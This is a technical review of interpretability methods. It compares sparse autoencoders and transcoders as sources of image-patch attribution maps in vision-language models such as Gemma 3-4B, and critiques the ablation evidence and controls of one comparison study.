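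The two tools differ in the target $y$ that $\hat{y}$ should match. An SAE reconstructs its own input, so $y = x$. A transcoder takes an MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output, so $y = \text{MLP}(x)$.

An SAE can be placed anywhere in a model. In the Gemma comparison, the SAE and the transcoder both approximate the MLP's output, but the SAE takes that output as its input, while the transcoder takes the MLP's input. Suppose an MLP adds "boat" to a token that already contains "mast" and "water". The SAE may learn a feature for "boat", but nothing in that feature relates it to masts or water. A transcoder feature does relate them, because its encoder row matches "mast" and "water" and its decoder vector writes "boat".

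*DifFRACT* (2026) found that transcoders' reconstructions in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] were about as accurate as those of SAEs, or slightly better, in all six places tested. The transcoders and SAEs differed only in the training objective and were compared at the same average number of active features. The transcoders matched the SAEs even though their task appears harder, since an SAE receives the very vector it has to rebuild.

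### Few active features, and what they miss

A dictionary with 40,960 features and no further restriction could rebuild a vector in countless ways, most of them impossible to interpret. One remedy is to add an L1 penalty to the training loss, equal to the sum of all activations multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$. The number of active features then depends on both the data and $\lambda$. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* lists SAEs of this kind for one CLIP image encoder, with an average of 10 active features per token in one layer and 1,718 in another.

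Top-k sparsity sets the number of active features directly, by keeping the $k$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero. Training then only has to minimise the reconstruction error. Damianos and colleagues keep 64 features, or 0.16% of the total. Yang and colleagues keep 48 and report that the method makes training more stable. A fixed number also has a drawback, because a patch of plain sky gets as many features as a patch of crowded quay.

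The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained,

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_n \lVert y_n - \hat{y}_n \rVert^2}{\sum_n \lVert y_n - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average target. A perfect dictionary scores 0, and one that always outputs the average scores 1. Damianos and colleagues report 0.078 for transcoders with an L1 penalty and 0.049 with top-64 sparsity. An FVU of 0.049 is less impressive than it looks. Because the measure squares lengths, the typical error is about 22% as long as the typical distance between an MLP output and the average ($\sqrt{0.049} \approx 0.22$).

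FVU also doesn't measure whether the missing part affects the model's output. *Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) cites an experiment in which replacing activations in GPT-4 with SAE reconstructions reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power.

### From features to one score per patch

To make a map for the word "boat", Damianos and colleagues first run a forward pass to get the activation of every feature at every image position. They then run a backward pass from the logit of "boat" to get the gradient $g_p^{(l)}$ of that logit with respect to the MLP output at position $p$ in layer $l$. Each of the gradient's 2,560 entries measures how fast the logit rises as the matching entry of the MLP output increases. They compute the score from the activations and gradients in four steps.

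1. Feature $i$ contributes the vector $f_i d_i$ to the reconstructed MLP output.
2. A small change $\delta$ in the MLP output changes the logit by about $\delta \cdot g$. One extra unit of the feature's activation therefore changes it by about $d_i \cdot g$.
3. Multiplying this by the actual activation gives $f_i\,(d_i \cdot g)$, an estimate of how much the feature contributes to the logit at this position.
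4. Adding the estimates for all features and layers gives the patch's score:

$$S_p = \sum_l \sum_i f_i^{(l)} \left( d_i^{(l)} \cdot g_p^{(l)} \right)$$

The activation measures how strongly the feature is present, and the dot product measures how much the target depends on the feature's output. For example, suppose the target is "boat" and three features are active on a patch. "Mast" has an activation of 5 and a dot product of 0.2, so it contributes 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. "Blue" has the highest activation, 8, but a dot product of only 0.01, so it contributes 0.08. "Aircraft" makes "boat" less likely. It has an activation of 2 and a dot product of −0.3, so it contributes −0.6. The patch's score is the sum of these contributions, 0.48.

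With 64 active features in each of 34 layers, each patch's score has up to 2,176 terms. The 64 terms from the last layer are always zero. No attention sublayer follows the last MLP to move information from an image position to the position where the model predicts the word, so the gradient at the image position is zero.

The score counts only what the MLPs write at image positions, so it leaves out what attention carries directly from an image token's original vector to the text. If the model names the boat mainly through this direct route, the boat's patches may get low scores.

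Some effects also count more than once. Suppose a feature in layer 5 causes the MLP in layer 10 to write "boat" at the same position. An ordinary gradient at layer 5 includes this later effect, and the layer-10 feature also gets credit for it. The scores can still rank patches, but they do not add up to the logit.

### Why a correct gradient can disagree with an ablation

The score uses a gradient, which estimates the effect of a very small change, whereas ablation makes a large one. The score and the measured effect of ablation can therefore disagree even if the researcher computes both correctly.

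In the following invented example, each of two patches supplies evidence $s = 3$, and ablating a patch reduces its evidence to zero. The score is the evidence multiplied by the slope.

| Contribution to the logit | Slope at $s=3$ | Score | Drop after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off: $5(1-e^{-s})$ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4.75 |
| Starts at a threshold: $\max(0,\, s-2)$ | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The map scores the threshold patch four times as high as the other patch, but removing the other patch lowers the logit almost five times as much. A contribution levels off when the model already has more evidence than necessary, as with a large boat that covers many tokens. Removing a little evidence then hardly changes the contribution, so the gradient is small, and the patches that matter most as a group can get low scores.

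Ablation also makes a different change from the one the score estimates. The score estimates the effect of removing the MLP outputs at one position, whereas ablation removes the patch before the language model runs. Attention weights then shift, the model recomputes every later feature, and the replacement value may have its own effect. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) describes a related difficulty in vision transformers, where the evidence for a class forms through interactions between patch tokens across layers.

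A third mismatch is one of scale, since the score predicts a change in the logit and the test usually measures probability.

A weak ablation result may therefore come from error in the gradient's straight-line estimate rather than from the dictionary. Comparing SAEs and transcoders with the same gradient does not remove this problem. If the two maps highlight different patches, the estimate may be good for one set and poor for the other.

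### Attribution graphs

A patch map gives the total for each position but does not show how the evidence got from the picture to the word. An attribution graph is meant to show that route, feature by feature. Researchers first developed the method for text-only language models, and Yang and colleagues (February 2026) present their study of Gemma 3-4B-IT as the first to apply it to a vision-language model.

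They trained one transcoder for each of the 34 MLPs, on 360,000 examples of text and of images with text. To make a graph for one picture and prompt, they replace each MLP with its transcoder and freeze the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the ReLUs at the values they have in that run. The rest of the computation is linear, so the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

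$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, \left( d_s^{\top} J\, u_t \right)$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s$ is its decoder vector and $u_t$ is the encoder vector of the later feature. The matrix $J$ describes how the frozen network carries a vector from the first place to the second. The formula multiplies an activation by a slope, as the patch score does, but it does so for each link in the chain separately.

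These links are the main reason to use transcoders. An SAE on the MLP's output comes after the MLP, so any link from an earlier feature would have to pass through the MLP's nonlinear units. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so the link ends at the encoder vector of one of the transcoder's features.

Because transcoders only approximate the MLP's output, Yang and colleagues also compute the reconstruction error $e(x) = \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)$, where TC is the transcoder's output. The error has its own node in the graph, which can influence later features, but the graph doesn't show what caused the error. If much of the influence on the word "boat" passes through error nodes, the named features account for only part of the prediction. The patch score has no error term, so the map leaves out whatever the dictionary misses, with no sign that anything is missing.

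In a vision-language model, information can get from the image to the text only through attention. Because the graph is built with attention frozen, it can show what attention carried from the hull to the final position, but not why the model attended to the hull. It also cannot predict the effect of an ablation that shifts attention elsewhere.

The graphs are large, so Yang and colleagues prune them and then have human experts group features with similar roles. For the prompt "This is the planet" and a photograph of Mars, the resulting circuit runs from a general visual feature for planets to one that combines the look of Mars with its name. Features for rockets and space shuttles were also active, although the photograph contains neither.

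Yang and colleagues test such circuits by changing a feature's activation by $\Delta z$ and adding $\Delta z\, d$ to the model's internal vector at that position, where $d$ is the feature's decoder vector. In the Mars example, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on those they had found for Earth. Later features and the model's output changed to Earth.

This is better evidence than a diagram alone, because it shows the features can control the output. It doesn't show that the original model relies on them to the extent the graph suggests. The experiments used the version of the model with transcoders in place of its MLPs, and the researchers judged the results by inspection. Adding a strong "Earth" direction might also push the output towards Earth whether or not the model normally uses that direction. A comparison with other features, changed by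 the same amount, would help separate these possibilities.

Another case shows how much interpretation a graph can require. Given a picture of a hand with six fingers, the model answered five. The graph contained a visual feature for a hand together with the number five, but none for six, and the logit for "6" was no higher than the logits for unrelated digits such as "7" or "1". Yang and colleagues could not tell whether the image encoder had failed to represent the sixth finger or the language model had not used that information.

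They list several other limits. They studied only one model, and the manual work involved makes circuits hard to evaluate quantitatively. For tasks such as arithmetic, they had difficulty separating features that carry out a computation from features that represent its result. They also saw many near-duplicate visual features, which they link to using a separate transcoder for each layer. A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers, might merge the duplicates. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, trained such transcoders on two CLIP image encoders. The reconstructions were accurate and largely preserved the encoders' ability to classify images, but this does not show that the method would work in a language model that receives image tokens.

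### Where a feature fires and what made it fire

Both the patch score and the attribution graph assign a feature to the position where it is active. That position may not be the part of the picture the feature responds to, because attention may have brought the evidence from somewhere else. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) treats the two as the same when it uses a feature's activations in a CLIP encoder as a soft outline of a concept, such as yellow flowers, so the outline can be misleading.

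In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied how often the patches where a feature is most active differ from the patches that cause its activation. They trained an SAE on each layer of the image encoder CLIP ViT-L/14. Their method, Causal Feature Explanation, uses an attribution method to trace a single feature's activation back to the input patches. In one picture, a feature they labelled "Despair" was most active on a patch of bare floor, but its activation traced back to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

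To check the traces, Han and colleagues ran insertion tests from a blank image, tracking the feature's activation instead of the probability of an answer. Patches chosen by tracing restored the activation much faster than patches chosen by where the feature was active. Tracing was slightly better even for features that fire on the thing they represent. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, worked best of the four attribution methods they tried, which included integrated gradients and plain gradients.

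Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features that fired away from their cause were rare before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14%. That figure is rough, because sampling error alone gives a range of about 8% to 22% with 100 features, and they acknowledge that the labelling is subjective. The SAEs were also Matryoshka SAEs, which train the first features to rebuild the input without the others. The first features therefore tend to be more general, so the share among all features could be higher or lower.

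The same problem can arise in Gemma, where image tokens exchange information in the encoder and again in the language model's attention sublayers. Suppose the floor patch gets the highest score because of a "Despair" feature in layer 20. If the experimenter paints over the floor, the pills and the face are still there, and the feature may still fire at the same position or at another one. The drop would then be small even though the feature at the floor position did contribute to the word. The experimenter would have to switch off the feature itself to test whether it contributed. Finding out which parts of the picture mattered would mean tracing each important feature back to its causes, as Han and colleagues do, which takes an extra forward and backward pass for each feature.

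Yang and colleagues use a substitute that takes less computation. They follow attention weights through the image encoder to map which parts of the picture each image token draws on, but report that these maps are hard to read and sometimes miss the relevant region.

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VisualScratchpad*, train an SAE on the image encoder rather than the language model, and weight each patch's activations by the attention from a word in the text to that patch. They then test the features by setting them to zero. In one example, LLaVA-Next-8B wrongly answered that an elderly person with a walker was sitting, and the answer changed to "standing" when they removed features for wheelchairs and sitting. A concept can return through a related feature after one is removed, so they group similar features and remove them together. The method does not capture what the language model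 does to the image tokens, and the removal step is essential because the method relies on attention weights to choose the features.

### A test of the score in image classifiers

Šula used the same product of activation and gradient to improve TransMM, an attribution method that combines attention weights with their gradients and propagates the result through the layers of a vision transformer. He trained SAEs on the transformer's residual stream (for natural images, he used SAEs trained by others) and computed a score for each patch in three selected layers. He turned each score into a factor that strengthens or weakens the attention to that patch before TransMM continues. A patch with a typical score gets a factor of 1, and the factor can range from 0.1 to 10 with the setting used for two of the three datasets.

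He compared the maps on chest X-rays (COVID-QU-Ex), endoscopy images (Hyperkvasir) and 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. Three tests measured faithfulness, all of them with removed patches replaced by the picture's average:

- SaCo removes groups of patches one group at a time and checks whether groups with higher scores cause larger drops. It runs from −1 to 1.
- Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of 20 patches and correlates the sum of their scores with the change in the logit.
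- Pixel flipping measures the area under the deletion curve, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Map | SaCo | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | TransMM | 0.459 | 0.309 | 93.17 |
| | With SAE scores | 0.507 | 0.442 | 83.06 |
| | With shuffled SAE | 0.434 | 0.319 | 96.66 |
| Endoscopy | TransMM | 0.504 | 0.479 | 94.50 |
| | With SAE scores | 0.656 | 0.525 | 92.82 |
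| | With shuffled SAE | 0.567 | 0.480 | 95.44 |
| ImageNet | TransMM | 0.250 | 0.314 | 8.83 |
| | With SAE scores | 0.337 | 0.358 | 8.52 |
| | With shuffled SAE | 0.242 | 0.250 | 9.70 |

The SAE scores improved every result over TransMM, and every improvement was statistically significant except the one in pixel flipping on the endoscopy images. Pixel flipping improved by only 1.8% on the endoscopy images and 3.5% on ImageNet, while SaCo improved by 30.3% and 34.8%. Šula suggests that TransMM already finds the most important patches and that the SAE scores mainly correct the ranking of moderately important ones. If so, a test that removes only the top few patches would show little of the improvement.

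On validation images, Šula also tested each factor of the score separately. Activations alone helped a little. Gradients alone mostly gave no improvement, although they beat the full score on SaCo for the endoscopy images. Their generally poor results are not surprising, because the gradients are summed over all 49,152 features, including those absent from the patch.

The score also made some maps worse. A feature for animal fur helped with dogs but lowered the attention to a giant panda's fur, and a feature for feathers and animal skin removed the bodies of vultures and eagles from their maps. The best single layers were mostly in the middle of the network. Šula links the less consistent results in late layers to Han and colleagues' finding that features there more often activate away from the part of the image that causes them to activate.

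For the shuffled SAE in the table, Šula randomly reassigned the decoder vectors, so that each activation was paired with another feature's direction. He concludes from its lower scores that the improvement depends on the meaning of the features. But shuffling also destroys the reconstruction, because the wrong directions no longer add up to the original vector. The control therefore shows that activations and directions have to match, but it doesn't show that the score needs a dictionary. A stricter control would multiply the gradient by the original activation vector, without an SAE. *Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating*, a workshop version of the method, shows that the resulting score differs from the summed SAE score only by the product of the gradient and the reconstruction error.

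## The direct comparison on Gemma 3-4B

A fair comparison of SAE and transcoder maps changes only the dictionary. The design that Damianos and colleagues published in May 2026 comes close. Both dictionaries approximate the same MLP outputs in the same model, have 40,960 features per layer with at most 64 active at a time, and are used in the same patch-score formula. The reporting is much weaker than the design, and the ablation results appear only as examples.

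### How they trained the dictionaries and ran the test

Damianos and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens in two stages. The first 200 million were text only, from Natural Instructions, a collection of written tasks. The other 300 million came from three datasets with images: COCO (captioned photographs), VQAv2 (questions about photographs) and CLEVR (questions about computer-generated scenes of simple shapes). COCO has captions but no instructions, so they added prompts such as "Describe the image". Training took about seven hours per layer on one A100 GPU, or roughly 240 GPU-hours for all 34 layers. They describe a single training procedure for both tools, which suggests that the SAEs and transcoders had the same data.

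Some evidence supports including images in the training. Yang and colleagues trained transcoders for the same model, and those trained on a mix of text and images left less variance unexplained in every layer than those trained on text alone, with the largest gap in the middle of the network. However, they measured each version on its own kind of data, so this is only weak evidence about how well either version handles image tokens.

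For the ablation test, Damianos and colleagues took photographs from Flickr30K, another captioned collection, and chose descriptive target tokens, mostly nouns and adjectives. They made one map per dictionary for each target, set the top 1, 5 or 10 patches to zero, and measured the drop in the target's probability, $\Delta p$, and the change in entropy, $\Delta H = H_{\text{original}} - H_{\text{ablated}}$. $\Delta H$ is negative when the ablation makes the model less certain.

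### The result

Damianos and colleagues report that zeroing the transcoder's patches lowered the target's probability more, and raised the entropy more, than zeroing the SAE's patches. This held in all six of their example figures (one with a single patch removed, two with five and three with ten), and the difference was clearest with five or ten patches. They also judged by eye that the transcoder's patches correspond better to the target word.

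The difference is less clear with a single patch, which is unsurprising because a model can usually still name an object from its remaining tokens. The larger rise in entropy is weak evidence by itself, since blank patches can also make the model less certain.

### What the study does not report

Damianos and colleagues give no average effect over a set of images, and their text and tables don't give the number of images or target words they tested. They also don't explain how they chose the examples. Suppose the two maps were equally good on average, and the difference between their effects varied from picture to picture along a bell curve. The transcoder map would then do better by more than one standard deviation in about 16 of every 100 pictures, and the SAE map would do so in another 16. Either group could supply the examples for six figures. A run of wins for transcoders would be statistical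 evidence if the examples were a random sample, but readers can't tell whether they were.

The abstract calls the effects of transcoder maps "stronger and more stable", but the paper contains no measure of stability. The word could refer to a smaller spread of $\Delta p$ across pictures, a lead that persists as the number of patches changes, or maps that stay the same when the dictionary is retrained. Each would need its own measurement. The examples at one, five and ten patches address the second meaning only informally.

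The test also has no baseline of random patches, so much of either map's effect could be damage that blanking any patches would cause. The paper doesn't report a comparison with a hand-drawn outline of the object, which might beat both maps.

Damianos and colleagues convert the positions of image tokens into pixel coordinates, which would let them either blank out squares of the photograph or zero the tokens themselves. They also do not specify which they did. A drop in probability would support a claim about the picture in the first case and about particular tokens in the second.

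They also write that they "integrate" the dictionaries into every layer, but it is unclear whether they read activations from an unchanged Gemma or replaced its MLPs with the dictionaries. If they replaced the MLPs, each map was tested on a different network. A larger drop for the transcoder map might then mean that the network with transcoders is more sensitive to blank patches, rather than that the map is better.

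Inspecting the code could resolve several of these questions. The paper says that code, trained transcoders and datasets will be released "upon acceptance", but gives no link to them. It does not mention releasing the trained SAEs, and without those, other researchers would have to train their own to repeat the comparison.

### What the evidence supports at face value

Damianos and colleagues list three limitations of their study. The training data may not cover rare or specialised kinds of images, they studied only one model, and their samples were "relatively small". In their impact statement, they advise practitioners to treat attribution maps and circuit traces as approximations that help with diagnosis, not as the true explanation. They do not discuss the missing baselines.

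Taken at face value, the examples show that the two dictionaries can produce different maps for the same word in the same picture. In the pictures shown, zeroing the transcoder's top patches disturbed the prediction more than zeroing the sparse autoencoder's. That is a good reason to run a larger test, but it doesn't establish how often the transcoder's patches have the larger effect, how much larger it is, or whether those patches contain more of the evidence for the word.

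Earlier comparisons in text-only models give no strong reason to expect either tool to do better. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that skip transcoders, a variant with an extra linear path from input to output, offer a better trade-off than SAEs between interpretable features and damage to the model's performance. But in *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google's earlier set of dictionaries for Gemma 2, transcoders raised the model's loss more than SAEs trained on MLP outputs did. Google's researchers suggested that transcoders may suit newer architectures less well, that other training choices may have helped SAEs more, or that the implementation may have contained an error. Neither comparison involved patch maps, and a dictionary can have interpretable features or preserve the model's performance without ranking image patches well.

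### The SAE in this comparison did not read a static state

Damianos and colleagues argue that SAEs decompose "static residual representations" and so miss the updates through which a model combines vision and language. The residual stream is the running vector at each position, to which every sublayer adds its result. For one layer,

$$r_{\text{after}} = r_{\text{before}} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

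An SAE on the residual stream decomposes $r_{\text{after}}$, which contains everything accumulated so far, so it cannot separate what this layer added from what was already there.

The general argument is common in the field. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) similarly describes SAEs as missing part of what an MLP does, because they reconstruct activations without modelling how the layer produced them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which introduced transcoders for language models, had the more specific aim of tracing circuits through MLPs in a way that holds for inputs in general, not just for one prompt.

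But the SAE in the Gemma experiment decomposes the MLP output, which is the last term in the equation. That term is the layer's update, which SAEs supposedly miss. Using the MLP output makes the comparison fairer, because both dictionaries approximate the same vectors and the same gradient applies to both. However, the experiment cannot show that decomposing updates works better than decomposing states, since both tools decomposed updates. They differed in whether their features came from the MLP's output or its input.

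A residual-stream SAE could do better or worse than either MLP map. Its map would include what attention carries directly from an image token's original vector to the text, which both MLP maps leave out, so it might highlight a boat that they don't. The same content stays in the stream from layer to layer, and a sum over all layers would count it many times, so the researcher would have to use one layer at a time or correct for the repetition.

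Google has already published the dictionaries for such a test. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer and sublayer of Gemma 3 at five sizes, including 4B. Google's download page, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, explains how to load residual-stream SAEs for the instruction-tuned 4B model. Yang and colleagues have also released their transcoders for that model. A researcher would first have to check how well each dictionary reconstructs image tokens. The test could then show whether the reported advantage depends on one particular set of trained dictionaries.

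### How far a transcoder follows the layer's own computation

Damianos and colleagues also call transcoders a "causal proxy" for what each layer computes. Accurately predicting an MLP's output is not enough to justify that term. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* notes, citing the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, that a transcoder can reach the right output by a different mechanism from the MLP's, such as a shortcut or a memorised pattern.

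*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested this on several models, including Gemma 3 4B. As an alternative to a transcoder, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and added a trained linear correction. This alternative reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately than transcoders did, but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. They conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear correction's training directly rewarded predictions close to the original.

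They also found that in late layers, many transcoder features are close copies of single MLP neurons, and these copies account for over half of all feature activations. The other features are a less reliable guide to the MLP, because they respond differently from it to small changes in the input and vary more between training runs. With about 32,000 features, the closest size to the 40,960 in the Gemma comparison, only about 9,800 features had a strong match in a second run, and these accounted for 30% of activations.

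The consequences are more serious for circuit traces than for patch maps. A trace follows the transcoder's computation from one feature to the next, so it is wrong wherever that computation differs from the MLP's. A patch score uses Gemma's gradients and takes only the activations and decoder vectors from the dictionary. The score could still change if the transcoder were retrained, and repeating the comparison with several training runs of each tool would show by how much.

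Damianos and colleagues use circuit traces to support two further claims, both of which they tested only with transcoders. The first is that descriptive words in captions depend on a few specific regions of the picture, which they again illustrate with examples. The second is that the shape of a trace helps predict hallucinations. They traced 150 of Gemma's answers to questions from the HaloQuest benchmark. GPT-5 had labelled 100 of these answers as hallucinated and 50 as correct. From each trace they computed five measures, such as how many layers a path crosses and how far apart the tokens it connects are. A simple classifier trained on these measures reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning that it scored a random hallucinated answer higher than a random correct one 68% of the time.

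The signal is real but small, as they acknowledge. Their random-guess baseline scored 0.55 with a margin of 0.05, although guessing should average 0.50, so scores from 150 answers are noisy. The most influential measure was the distance between connected tokens, which averaged 64.5 positions for hallucinated answers and 69.6 for correct ones. Longer questions or answers could increase this distance by themselves, and the study does not control for length. In any case, the result has no bearing on whether transcoders make better patch maps than SAEs.

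An appendix also qualifies the claim that the features are interpretable. Over 10,000 Flickr30K samples, only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer responded to just one vocabulary token, while about half responded to 21 to 100. Damianos and colleagues conclude that the features do not each stand for one concept. Counting tokens is a strict test, because a good feature for boats would respond to "boat", "boats", "ship" and "sail". But 45 features responded to every token in the sample, and it is hard to see what single concept those could represent.

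### The control with questions that do not need the picture

Damianos and colleagues ran a control, called False Visual Grounding, to check that transcoder maps don't attribute the answer to the image regardless of the question. They paired photographs with unrelated questions, such as "What is 20 + 30?" and "What is the capital of France?", made a transcoder map for each answer and zeroed the top patches. The probability of the answer and the entropy hardly changed, and the selected patches had no visible connection to the answer. They take this as evidence that transcoder maps respond selectively to meaningful visual information.

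The ablation result does not support that conclusion, because it would be the same for any map, good or bad. If Gemma can answer "Paris" without the photograph, the answer will stay the same after zeroing the transcoder's ten patches, the SAE's ten patches, ten random patches or ten patches from the top left corner. The negligible change confirms that these questions don't need the picture, which is why they were chosen.

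The appearance of the patches is not informative either. A ranking always has a top ten, even if every score is almost zero. The selected patches were bound to look irrelevant because no region of an unrelated photograph shows the sum of 20 and 30.

The control could still be useful if the researchers compared the sizes of the scores, which the ranking throws away. A map that correctly reflects the model's indifference to the picture should give the image positions very low scores for "Paris" and much higher ones for a caption word such as "boat". One way to measure this is the image's share of the total:

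$$R = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{image}} |S_p|}{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{image}} |S_p| + \sum_{p\,\in\,\text{text}} |S_p|}$$

where $S_p$ is the score at position $p$, computed for text tokens in the same way as for image tokens. If $R$ fell sharply for trivia questions with transcoders but not with SAEs, that would be evidence of an advantage for transcoders. If it fell equally for both, the control would not separate them. Damianos and colleagues ran only transcoders, so the difference is unknown. They do report that the circuit traces for these questions had minimal links from the image to the answer, which is closer to the right kind of evidence, but they put no number on it.

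The patch score uses the gradient of a single logit, so a photograph that raises the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon" equally could get a high score without changing the model's preference between them. Using the difference between the two logits avoids this.

A more demanding version would include questions that depend on the image to different degrees. A model might guess the colour of a banana fairly well without seeing it, but not the colour of a car. For each question, the researcher would replace the whole image, record how much the log-odds of the answer fall, and check whether $R$ is higher for questions with larger falls. A map that highlights the image regardless of the question would fail this test. The researcher could test both dictionaries on the same questions.

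## Why adding up all features can hide the difference between the two methods

The patch score in the Gemma comparison adds up the contributions of all features at an image position. This sum depends only on the vector that the features rebuild together, so two very different dictionaries can produce the same map. This follows from the formula that Damianos and colleagues published, but they do not report it as a result.

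### How the features drop out

For one patch and one layer, let $h$ be the true MLP output, $g$ the gradient of the target's logit with respect to it, $b$ the decoder bias and $e$ the reconstruction error. A dictionary then splits the output exactly into

$$h = \sum_i f_i d_i + b + e$$

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use this decomposition for SAEs in a text-only model. It also holds for a transcoder. The patch score multiplies every feature at this position by the same gradient, so the gradient can move outside the sum:

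$$\sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot g) = \Big(\sum_i f_i d_i\Big)\cdot g = (h - e - b)\cdot g$$

The left side is the layer's contribution to the published score. The right side contains no individual feature, and it doesn't depend on whether the activations came from the MLP's input, as in a transcoder, or from its output, as in an SAE.

Suppose $h = (3,1)$ and $g = (1,2)$, with no error or bias. One dictionary has the features $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with activations 3 and 1. They contribute $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $1 \times 2 = 2$, a total of 5. A second dictionary has the features $(1,1)$ and $(2,0)$, each with an activation of 1. They contribute 3 and 2, again a total of 5. Both totals must equal $h \cdot g = 3 + 2 = 5$, because each dictionary's features, multiplied by their activations, add up to $h$.

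Subtracting the SAE's score from the transcoder's removes $h$ as well:

$$S_{\text{TC}} - S_{\text{SAE}} = \sum_l \left(e_{\text{SAE}} - e_{\text{TC}} + b_{\text{SAE}} - b_{\text{TC}}\right)\cdot g$$

where each vector belongs to layer $l$. As both dictionaries improve and their biases become small or similar, the two maps converge. If the biases are also negligible, both approach the plain product of gradient and activation, $\sum_l h \cdot g$. Computing that product takes one forward and one backward pass and no dictionary.

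If the published maps are plain sums of this kind, the larger ablation effects of transcoders must come from differences in the dictionaries' reconstruction errors and constant terms, not from how transcoders divide an MLP's computation into features. The derivation does not apply to circuit traces, which follow links between individual features and therefore depend on the features' directions.

### Why errors and biases can still change a map

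A difference that comes only from reconstruction errors can still be an advantage. If the SAE misses the part of a token that leads the model to "boat" and the transcoder captures it, the transcoder's map will be more faithful. That would show that the transcoder reconstructs better in a direction that matters for the word, but not that decomposing a layer's function works better than decomposing its output.

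The average size of the errors, which Damianos and colleagues report as nearly equal for the two dictionaries, does not show whether this happened. The change in the score depends on the part of the error that lies along the gradient. In the example, the errors $(0.2, -0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.2)$ have the same length. The first has a dot product of 0 with the gradient and leaves the score at 5, while the second has a dot product of 0.5 and lowers it to 4.5. In Gemma's 2,560 dimensions, a random error would be almost at right angles to the gradient, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. An error of the same length with a cosine of 0.2 would change the score ten times as much.

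Errors are not random, however. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of an SAE's error vector and over 90% of its norm. The contexts that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were also mostly the ones that smaller SAEs reconstructed poorly. The effect on a map depends on the form of the error. If a dictionary makes every vector 10% too short, then $e = 0.1h$, and every score shrinks by 10% but the ranking stays the same. If vectors are 5% too short in some layers and 30% too short in others, the map gives less weight to the layers with the larger error, and the ranking can change.

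Errors may be larger on image tokens than on text tokens. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied text SAEs to the image tokens of a model built on Gemma 2. Errors were high in the early layers and did not fall to the level of text tokens until the last layers. In a model built on LLaMA, they stayed high in every layer. Training on images does not necessarily remove the gap. When *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) adapted text SAEs to a vision-language model, the versions trained on image tokens levelled off at a higher error than those trained on text alone.

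*Line of Sight* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It trained SAEs on images with text, and replacing all image tokens with their SAE reconstructions lowered accuracy on visual questions only slightly. Damianos and colleagues also trained on images, so their dictionaries may be closer to this case. But a small loss of accuracy does not guarantee an accurate map, because a model can still answer correctly from the remaining evidence when the ranking of patches changes.

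Errors also vary between patches. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) measured SAEs on several image encoders and found that they left a smaller fraction of variance unexplained on high-norm tokens than on all tokens together. For CLIP-L/14, the fraction was 0.042 on high-norm tokens and 0.176 on all tokens. For the large version of SigLIP2, it was 0.001 and 0.042. But the patch score depends on absolute error, which can still be large for a high-norm token when the relative error is small.

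The bias is the same vector at every patch, but its effect on the score varies with the gradient. With a bias of $(0.5, 0)$, a patch whose gradient is $(1,2)$ loses 0.5, and a patch whose gradient is $(-1,2)$ gains 0.5. If the SAE and the transcoder have the same bias, it cancels in the difference between their maps but still affects the ranking of patches in each map.

A dictionary that reconstructs $h$ less accurately can produce a better map. Suppose $h$ contains a component that appears on many background patches, and the gradient overestimates the effect of removing it. A dictionary that misses this component leaves it out of the score, so the background patches rank lower. Ablating the top-ranked patches would then have a larger effect for the dictionary with the larger reconstruction error. A larger ablation effect is therefore not evidence of better reconstruction or better features.

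### When the features do not drop out

The cancellation happens only if we add the signed contributions of all features and use the same gradient for both dictionaries. It no longer happens if we take the absolute value of each contribution before adding, or if we keep only the strongest features. A third dictionary for the same example shows both effects. Its features are $(1,3)$ and $(2,-2)$, each with an activation of 1.

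| Features (activation) | Contributions | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Strongest feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) (3) and (0,1) (1) | 3 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| (1,1) (1) and (2,0) (1) | 3 and 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| (1,3) (1) and (2,−2) (1) | 7 and −2 | 5 | 9 | 7 |

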